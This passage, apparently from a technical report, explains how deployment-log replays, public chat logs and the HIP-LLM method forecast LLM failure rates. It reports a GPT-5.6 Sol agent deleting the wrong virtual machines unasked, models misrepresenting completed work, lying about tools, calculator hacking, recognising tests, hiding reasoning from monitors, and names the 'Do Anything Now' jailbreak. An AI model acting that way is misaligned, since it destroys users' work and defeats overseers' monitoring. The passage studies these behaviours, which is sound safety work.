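| Non-violent crime | 13.2 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The adjustment brings the forecasts for harassment and hate closer to the observed rates but makes the other two worse. Across all nine content categories, the geometric mean error falls only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The distortion evidently varies between models.

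OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. Two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce about one "significant" change in every ten categories.

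The replay itself had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

OpenAI could not carry out the fifth step for GPT-5.5, however, because it had changed its simulation too much to compare the old forecasts fairly with the new production rates. In April it forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would count as harassment. In July it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the sixfold difference is therefore probably due to a change in measurement. To check its forecasts, a company has to keep using the old measuring procedure until it has the production results.

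### How much rates vary within one deployment

The rate of a given misbehaviour changes from week to week even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between one model and the next. In the quarter of categories with the largest variation, the rate varied more between models.

Users' requests are only one reason for the variation. OpenAI also updates ChatGPT's standing instructions during a deployment, which can change how the model behaves. Some of the variation is also due to chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, and the count could easily double or fall to zero the next.

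This affects the choice of prefixes. A long period covers more seasonal variation, but a short recent one is more like the coming weeks. The team used a long period, then concluded from these results that recent data might have been better. Its GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from a period that included the Christmas holidays and ended on 31 January, 40 days before the forecast period began.

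Recent logs don't help if the new model attracts new uses. All the releases in the study were similar chat models, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming the results would hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider replaying public conversations instead.

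### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replayed conversations should contain few clues that they are tests, because real people wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others might grade or oversee it.

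| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks | SWE-Bench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% | 29.06% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

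Simulated rates were close to the real ones but lower on all three measures. One reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and a replay without simulated tools may have fewer such surprises. If so, the simulation would also miss misbehaviour that starts with a failed tool.

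Two of the three measures, and the graders for misaligned behaviour, depend on the model writing down what it is thinking, which it may do less reliably in future. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A fall in the measured rate of deception could therefore mean less deception or less candid reasoning.

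### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read and change files, run programs and contact other computers, and those computers have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

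OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write the tool's responses. The team tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, all from cases where it could recover the complete state of the code. The simulating model had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call gets an identical answer and a service that was down stays down;
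- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that need no network;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To judge realism, the team showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

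A result near 50% means that this particular judge couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI later repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, and the simulated version won 42% of the time. The simulation may have been less convincing for the newer model, or the newer judge may have been better at detecting simulations.

Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks is a more direct check, and it gave rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI has also compared a forecast for agents with later observations. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed increases of similar size. In one case, an employee had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it cleared out three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved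 work.

For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and counted about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.01% for serious cases with GPT-5.5. At that rate, 54,000 tasks would contain about five serious cases, and a drop from ten to five could easily be chance.

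### How rare a behaviour the method can detect

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. The team based this rate on how common a behaviour has to be for the audit to almost certainly catch it.

It assumed that the audit notices any new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. For a behaviour with true rate θ, a sample of N replies contains λ = Nθ cases on average. When θ is small, the chance of getting fewer than 10 is very nearly:

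e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

The team wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything and allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour. Dividing the 5% equally gives each kind a 0.5% chance of escaping. Setting the expression to 0.005 and solving gives λ of about 20. A behaviour must therefore occur 20 times on average to be nearly certain of occurring at least 10 times. With 700,000 replies:

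θ = 20 / 700,000 = 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000

Below that rate the chance of detection drops quickly.

| True rate | Average number of cases in 700,000 replies | Chance of at least 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 70,000 | 10 | 54% |
| 1 in 140,000 | 5 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 | practically none |

The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But new kinds of misbehaviour could still occur many times a day. If a behaviour just below the limit were equally common across ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, it would occur about 70,000 times a day.

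The 700,000 replies also date from after the release. Under the same rule, the lowest rate measurable by replaying 200,000 prefixes, the number of conversations the team had from GPT-5.2, is 20 / 200,000, or one reply in 10,000. OpenAI says its experiments could measure behaviour as rare as one in 200,000. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average, and none 37% of the time.

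The calculation assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that occurs 10 times. The only evidence for this from ChatGPT is one success. The audit would have found calculator hacking before release if it had been run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

OpenAI's tests of its monitor for coding agents suggest that novel behaviour is easier to miss. The team removed one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to test how it would rate misbehaviour its instructions didn't cover. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. But it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. If the ChatGPT audit recognised only half of the cases of a new behaviour, the limit would double to one reply in 17,500.

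Larger samples lower the limit in proportion, but a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would need 200 million replays to produce 20 cases on average. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such failures, but this method can't reveal a failure that none of the old conversations would provoke.

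## WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M: public logs as a substitute for private ones

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can download two public logs of about a million conversations each, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Real people wrote the messages in both, but on free research websites, so their requests may differ from those of a commercial chatbot's customers.

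### How researchers collected the logs

To collect WildChat, a team from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities offered free access to two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and demonstrations. One chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice before they could type anything, first to the collection and sharing of their data and then to its publication (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). The team deleted names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a code.

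LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could talk to one model or see two models answer the same prompt side by side. Chatbot Arena, a part of the site, lets visitors vote for the better answer and ranks models by the votes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) treat acceptance of the site's terms of use as consent. They tried to remove conversations with personal details but deliberately kept offensive and repeated ones.

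| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models, mostly open ones |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| English | 53% of turns | 78% of turns |
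| Next languages | Chinese 13%, Russian 12% | Portuguese, Russian, Chinese |

The number of IP addresses is only a rough guide to the number of users. Zhao and colleagues found that some visitors' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

How the researchers ran the websites also affected the logs. The WildChat team suspended its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons. Nearly half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default model.

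### Who used the websites, and for what

Zhao and colleagues think that most of their visitors worked in or around IT, since Hugging Face attracts such people, and that others came from links on Reddit. Zheng and colleagues describe their visitors as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

In a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, 62% began with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and 7% with a request for code. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, writing made up 28% of messages and programming 4%. The two studies define and count categories differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap in writing's share.

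A tester who knows the real shares can reweight the log. Suppose writing is 28% of a company's requests and 62% of the log's. Each writing conversation then counts 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.45 times, and every other conversation counts 0.72 / 0.38 = 1.89 times. The unequal weights cost some precision, so the size of an equally informative sample in the right proportions is:

100,000 / (0.28² / 0.62 + 0.72² / 0.38) ≈ 67,000

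Losing a third of such a large sample matters little, but the weights correct only the split between writing and everything else. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both logs, shows the requests for image-generator prompts that Clio also found in WildChat, and a group of conversations about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A company whose customers mostly draft emails would still test too many image prompts, whatever weight it gave writing as a whole.

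Consent may also change the mix of requests, because people who have just agreed to have their conversations published are probably less likely to ask about a debt or an illness.

### Jailbreaks, scripts and greetings

Many users tried to make the models break their rules. The most frequent jailbreak prompt in WildChat, which tells the model to write sexually explicit stories without restrictions, appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. Another, "Do Anything Now", appears 2,337 times and comes from 531 users. The explicit-story prompt was used 1.7 times as often as "Do Anything Now", but by less than half as many people. Zhao and colleagues found that many users had copied these prompts word for word from the internet.

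The measured share of harmful messages also depends on the classifier. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.1% of user messages in WildChat and Detoxify flagged 8.1%. Only 3.7% were flagged by both, while 10.5% were flagged by at least one. When the WildChat team checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so a profile based on either tool alone would give toxic messages too little weight.

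In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations containing a user message that the moderation tool flagged varies widely between models on the same website. It is about 3% for Vicuna-13B and 23% for the larger Vicuna-33B. Repeated prompts may account for some of the difference, because the figures include duplicates. Even so, a tester who took the profile from Vicuna-33B's conversations would give harmful requests seven times the weight they would get from Vicuna-13B's.

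*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M as a set of evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts first. Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 conversations into 20 topics and found that two of the topics contained many messages built on the same template. They suspect that someone submitted these messages in batches with a script.

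Deleting repeated messages would remove genuine ones as well as scripted ones. In the WildChat sample that OpenAI later replayed, 3% of conversations consisted of a single greeting, because people do open a chatbot and type "hi". At that rate, a million conversations would include about 30,000 greetings, and keeping only one copy of each message would remove nearly all of them.

### Benchmarks made from the hardest prompts

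Several teams have built benchmarks from these logs by selecting difficult prompts, because easy ones do little to show which model is better. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score prompts by how well they would test a model, then compared the scores with visitors' votes. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 52% of the votes on the 50 prompts with the top scores, but in only 22% on 50 prompts with the lowest scores.

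Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how they made Arena-Hard:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English.
2. A clustering program sorted the rest into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge.
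4. They discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, which left about 500 topics.
5. They chose 250 of these topics at random and drew two prompts from each.

The prompts are real, but a topic with 5,000 prompts gets two tests, the same number as a topic with 20. Step 4 also removes topics that consist mostly of trivial messages, however common they are.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) kept more of the usage mix. It started from WildChat, kept one conversation per device, and removed very short and very long messages, conversations of more than five turns, toxic or non-English ones, and near-duplicates. Three models then rated the difficulty of each remaining task, and *WildBench* dropped those that all three called easy or very easy. It sampled 1,500 of the rest in roughly WildChat's proportions across 12 categories, such as coding and creative writing,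 and 1,024 remained after human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones. The categories therefore have realistic shares, but the tasks within each category are harder than what people usually ask.

Selecting hard tasks can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose 70% of requests are easy and 30% are hard.

| | Failure rate, easy requests | Failure rate, hard requests | Failure rate in use |
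| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.2% | 6% | 1.94% |
| Model B | 1% | 5% | 2.20% |

Model B wins on a benchmark of hard requests, although its users would see more failures. Reweighting can't correct this, because the benchmark contains no easy requests.

The benchmarks' scores aren't failure rates. In WildBench, GPT-4-Turbo grades each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist. WildBench then subtracts 5 from the grade and doubles the result, and the leaderboard appears to multiply the average by ten, so GPT-4o's score of 65.3 means an average grade of about 8.3. An average doesn't show how many answers were bad, since eight 8s have the same average as seven 9s and a 1.

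Discarding usage frequencies makes sense for ranking models. Li and colleagues compared 250 hard prompts from WildChat with 250 random ones. Model rankings from the hard prompts had a rank correlation of 0.92 with rankings from Chatbot Arena's voters, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. But this correlation measures agreement with people who mostly came to compare models, and it doesn't show how well either set predicts failures among ordinary users.

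*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) comes closer to operational testing because it examines a random sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations. But before sampling, the researchers kept only English conversations and removed immediate refusals and anything WildChat labels adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The failure rates therefore apply to fairly ordinary English requests, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since the researchers studied the original replies.

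### OpenAI's comparison with real failure rates

Testing whether a public log can stand in for a private one requires access to both. In June 2026 Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five newer models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write a new last reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 real conversations with each model.

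The correlation between the WildChat rates and the real ones was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the replay gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is precise enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show whether a model meets a set target.

Two publications report this work, and their figures differ because they cover different models. The paper by Williams and colleagues leaves out o3 and GPT-5.

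| | Blog post (five models) | Paper (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error with WildChat, all categories | – | 2.44× |
| Average error with recent ChatGPT conversations, all categories | – | 1.75× |
| Misaligned behaviour with WildChat, grader sees the model's reasoning | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| Misaligned behaviour with WildChat, grader doesn't see it | 4.0× | 3.1× |
| Comparing models on the same misbehaviour | average rank correlation 0.57 | 63.9% of pairs in the right order |

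The last two rows matter most to outside graders, who have to work without a model's raw reasoning because companies rarely publish it. The average loss of accuracy is modest and, in the paper, not statistically significant. But for "concealed uncertainty", in which a model presents a guess as settled fact, the blog post reports that the error grew about threefold.

The ranking results are better than chance but not strong. With five models, swapping the first and third gives a rank correlation of 0.6. Random guessing would pick the better of two models half the time, so 63.9% is a limited improvement.

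Repeating GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have given a typical error of about 1.8×, based on the rates in the paper. The comparison with the WildChat replay's 2.44× is inexact, because that figure averages three models, but it suggests that a company's latest published rates may be a better forecast than a replay. The replay is more useful when a company publishes no rates, and for finding new kinds of failure. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, appeared in the replay about as often as in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

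Some of the error comes from sample size. GPT-5.4's real rate for extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, so a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about five cases if WildChat were a perfect match. Even then, chance alone could easily put the count anywhere between one and nine. A larger replay would reduce this error, and WildChat has enough conversations to make it ten times as large.

The WildChat replay tests the last reply in each conversation, so every conversation counts once, whereas OpenAI's replay of its own logs gives long conversations more weight. About 67% of the WildChat sample had two user messages or fewer, so it contained little material for finding failures that develop over a long conversation.

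### Where the public log fails

Forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. Errors that large can occur when a replay contains almost no cases of a behaviour that is fairly common in real use.

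WildChat's users had a plain chat window with no tools for browsing or running programs. Their messages rarely call for the long tasks in which a model might claim to have done something it hasn't. Because the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent conversations than the programming agent Codex, the study doesn't show how large the errors would be for agents.

Outside researchers would also be at a disadvantage compared with OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. A researcher using a company's API may get different behaviour, and would have to write graders that match the company's definitions.

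The results may also overstate how well the method works. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the log would predict failures in other companies' models equally well. Developers may have trained newer models on WildChat, which anyone can download, and a model may behave better on messages it has trained on. The WildChat team held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench to avoid this problem.

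### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare four AI developers. They collected replies from 15 of the developers' models to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, because companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

They compared the results with published scores from Petri, a tool made at Anthropic. Petri's test conversations are entirely synthetic. A model writes them over several turns to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. For the eleven models in both sets of results, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973. They agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, a difference equivalent to moving one model two places.

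It is odd that ordinary chats, including a fair number of greetings, should give nearly the same ranking as scenarios designed to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right:

- Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap replay of public chats would tell researchers something about dangerous behaviour.
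- Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts or a poor sense of what to refuse. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would reveal little about rare, severe failures.

Ranking the models again using only Petri's most serious findings could help distinguish these explanations. If the agreement with WildChat disappeared, the second would be more likely.

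Release dates may also contribute to the agreement between the two methods. Both show a similar trend over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better will rank a mix of old and new models in much the same order. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter check.

The evidence has two further weaknesses. Some models in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their names from the release dates. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model used as a judge may favour other OpenAI models. Regrading with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

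### Newer logs and records of coding agents

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses it to repeat an analysis of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whose logs the researchers couldn't publish. One cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 IP addresses, an average of about 218 each. About 2.5 million conversations remained, but daily traffic in the later months had huge spikes that didn't look like people chatting. The researchers therefore used only conversations from before September 2024, which gave them about four months more than the original WildChat.

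For coding agents, several public records now include the tool calls that WildChat lacks.

- *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from programmers who install a logging tool and agree to share the results. By September 2026 it had over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls from more than 700 code projects.
- *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent in 40,565 popular public projects. The researchers didn't ask developers to opt in, and they included failed sessions.
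- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 chat histories that programmers had left in public projects.

A tester can estimate a profile from such records, but only for public code. Programmers at a bank may give an agent different work. Sessions from the same project also tend to resemble one another. The 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in the combined dataset come from only 198 projects, about 29 each, so they carry less information about programmers in general than the same number of sessions from separate projects would.

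AgentLogs has an advantage for estimating failure rates because developers didn't choose which of their sessions to include. If developers are less likely to share a session that went badly, a log of volunteered sessions will make agents look more reliable than they are. The 635,886 sessions in AgentLogs belong to 363,624 tasks, so a tester has to decide whether a task that succeeds on its second session counts as a failure.

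*Trace2Eval* (2026) turns private agent traffic into a test suite. It sampled 20,000 records from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code, and labelled those by attributes such as type of task, technical field and the user's role. It then chose 129 tasks whose mix of labels matched the traffic. By comparison, SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, has a much larger share of debugging tasks.

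The final selection also favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones, so a score on the 129 tasks, like a WildBench score, isn't a failure rate. The sampling took about the same number of records each day. If each weekday were twice as busy as each weekend day, weekend use would make up 29% of the sample but only 17% of real traffic.

Outsiders can't yet tell how closely failure rates from any of these agent records would match those in private use. Williams and colleagues caution that their WildChat results apply to chat and that public agent records would need a separate comparison with real deployments.

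## HIP-LLM: estimating reliability when the usage mix is uncertain

The shop's failure rate of 0.37% is only as accurate as its profile, and a tester without good logs has to guess part of that profile. HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for large language models) gives a range of plausible answers instead of one figure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, November 2025) describes the method. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a stated belief and updates it with test results.

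### Tasks, subdomains and domains

HIP-LLM groups tasks into subdomains and subdomains into domains. Coding is a domain, for example, and basic Python is one of its subdomains. The profile has a part for each level: how likely each task is within its subdomain, what share of the domain each subdomain makes up, and what share of all use each domain makes up. With two domains of two subdomains each, the chance that the model succeeds on the next task is:

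W₁(Ω₁₁θ₁₁ + Ω₁₂θ₁₂) + W₂(Ω₂₁θ₂₁ + Ω₂₂θ₂₂)

Each θ is the success rate in one subdomain, each Ω is that subdomain's share of its domain, and each W is a domain's share of all use. This is the weighted sum from the shop example, except that it uses successes instead of failures and applies the weights in two stages. A Python programmer can look only at the θ for Python.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that the model completes the next n tasks, drawn independently from the profile, without a failure. If the success rate p were known exactly, this would be pⁿ. The shop's assistant succeeds on 99.63% of requests, so a customer has a 96% chance of making ten requests without a failure and a 69% chance of making a hundred.

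The formula applies only if each task starts in a fresh conversation, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude long conversations and agents.

### What an imprecise prior is

A prior is the belief a Bayesian starts from, and it can be thought of as a number of imaginary test results. Suppose someone wants to know how often a coin lands heads, and starts with two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails. After ten real tosses with three heads, the estimate is (3 + 2) / (10 + 4) ≈ 36%.

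Another person might start with different imaginary tosses and get a different answer. An imprecise prior is a set of priors, for people who can't justify choosing just one. If the set allows between one and three imaginary heads and between one and three imaginary tails, the estimate ranges from 4/14 = 29% to 6/14 = 43%. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 31% to 38% for this example, which doesn't match their formula.) After 100 real tosses with 30 heads, the range shrinks to between 30% and 32%, because the imaginary tosses matter less.

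In HIP-LLM, the subdomains of one domain share a prior, which consists of an expected success rate and a number of imaginary tests that determines how much weight that rate gets. The tester gives ranges for these two values. A program then tries many combinations, updates each with the test results, and reports the lowest and highest reliability estimates.

The ranges need to be chosen carefully. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. They represent this belief with one parameter between 8 and 18 and another between 2 and 4. The expected rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so these ranges also allow a rate of 67% (from 8 and 4), which is much more pessimistic than what the assessor believes.

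### GPT-4o on two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The reading benchmarks were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of RACE-H questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

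Suppose one group of users asks mostly questions like BoolQ's and another mostly questions like RACE-H's. Simple arithmetic with these scores gives:

| Mix of questions | GPT-4o, next question right | GPT-4o, next ten all right | Sonnet 4.5, next question right | Sonnet 4.5, next ten all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 83.8% | 17% | 88.8% | 30% |
| 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | 62.3% | 0.9% | 85.2% | 20% |

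The change in mix lowers GPT-4o's chance of answering a single question correctly by 21 percentage points and makes a run of ten correct answers about 19 times less likely. Sonnet 4.5's chance falls by less than 4 points because its two scores are close together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied RACE-H's share between 10% and 90%.

An error in the profile changes the overall estimate by the size of the error times the difference between the success rates. Moving 60% of use between the two tests changes GPT-4o's result by 0.6 × 35.7 = 21.4 points. A tester can therefore save effort by measuring shares precisely only where failure rates differ a lot. If two types fail equally often, a mistake about how use divides between them does not change the overall estimate.

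None of these mixes describes real users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage logs, so they simulated profiles from the sizes of the benchmarks. Coding got 14.9% of the weight and reading 85.1% because the reading benchmarks contain more questions. They say such a profile isn't suitable for a real deployment.

HIP-LLM also allows the shares to be uncertain, but the published theorems and main experiments treat them as fixed. The ranges in the results therefore come from the priors and the limited number of tests. The tester has to add the uncertainty about the profile.

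Uncertainty about the usage mix can change the estimated chance of succeeding on every task in a run. If a tester thinks a GPT-4o user is equally likely to have either of the two mixes, the average success rate is 73.05%, which gives a 4.3% chance of ten successes in a row (0.7305¹⁰). But the user has one mix or the other, so the correct figure is 8.9%, the average of the chances under each mix (17% and 0.9%). Averaging the profile first therefore cuts the estimate by about half.

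### How well the method did

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' reliability estimate for GPT-4o doesn't match their published scores and weights, which put the model at about 68%, well behind the other three at 80% or 81%. They report an expected reliability of 0.80 to 0.87 on the next task for all four models, with GPT-4o in second place. The scores on the individual tests are probably a safer guide than the ranking.

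They also compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods on an artificial system whose true reliability was 58.6%. They simulated 1,900 test results and gave each method three profiles: the true one, one with random errors of 20% in its shares, and one based on the number of tests in each subdomain. A basic Bayesian model that shared no information between subdomains was off by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. HIP-LLM gave a range of central estimates for each profile. All three ranges were below 58.6%, but the wider 90% intervals included it.

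With 19,000 simulated results, the published figures can't all be right, because for two of the profiles HIP-LLM's central estimates lie below its own 90% interval. So the comparison gives little reason to think HIP-LLM is more accurate than the basic model. Its advantage is that the tester can see how much the answer depends on the prior.

### A range for each share, from a log

When a log exists, the tester can use it to put limits on the shares. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for this in a November 2026 paper that extends HIP-LLM to systems of several cooperating agents. If a type of request appears m times in a log of M requests, its estimated share lies between:

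m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s is the number of imaginary requests, which the analyst chooses. A request type's share is at its lower limit when none of these requests belong to it and at its upper limit when all of them do. The shares can't all be at their upper limits at once because they depend on the same s requests. In the worst case, all the imaginary requests belong to the type that fails most often, and in the best case, they all belong to the type that fails least often.

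With s = 2 and the shop's failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the results are:

| Requests in the log | Disputed charges in the log | Estimated share of disputes | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98% to 2.94% | 0.36% to 0.56% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% to 1.20% | 0.37% to 0.39% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.000% to 1.002% | 0.37% |

These ranges understate the uncertainty because they cover only the choice of prior, not the chance variation in which requests were logged. If a log of 1,000 requests contains ten disputes, a standard 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the share of delivery questions rises or falls to compensate, the overall failure rate is between 0.32% and 0.45%. A tester with a small log should use the confidence interval, or report both it and the range from the priors.

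Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they didn't use the formula in their experiment. They studied a program that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard warnings. In the version they tested, three models read the same page and a voting rule kept the warnings that most of them reported. They assumed that 20% of requests would be for chemicals with one warning and 80% for chemicals with several.

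The estimated failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2% for the voting system and 0.05% to 3.6% for the best single model, GPT-5-mini. Voting protected the system from the weakest model, which failed on 30 of 90 runs, but adding two weaker models to the best one didn't clearly help.

Tunctürk and colleagues then let the share of single-warning chemicals vary from 5% to 35%. The voting system's range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of that width was there before they varied the profile, so more tests would have narrowed the range more than a better usage log would have. Any tester can make the same comparison to decide whether to spend money on collecting usage data or on running tests.

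The experiment used only nine chemicals, with ten runs per model for each. Repeated runs on one chemical are not independent, just like the reworded questions in the shop example. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the voting system's range widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, and they could no longer distinguish the system from the best model.

### Estimating use that the log has not yet shown

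Limits on each share help only with types of request that are already on the tester's list. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing. They worked on the problem while trying to break Germany's Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). The Good-Turing estimate is:

share of use in types not yet seen ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

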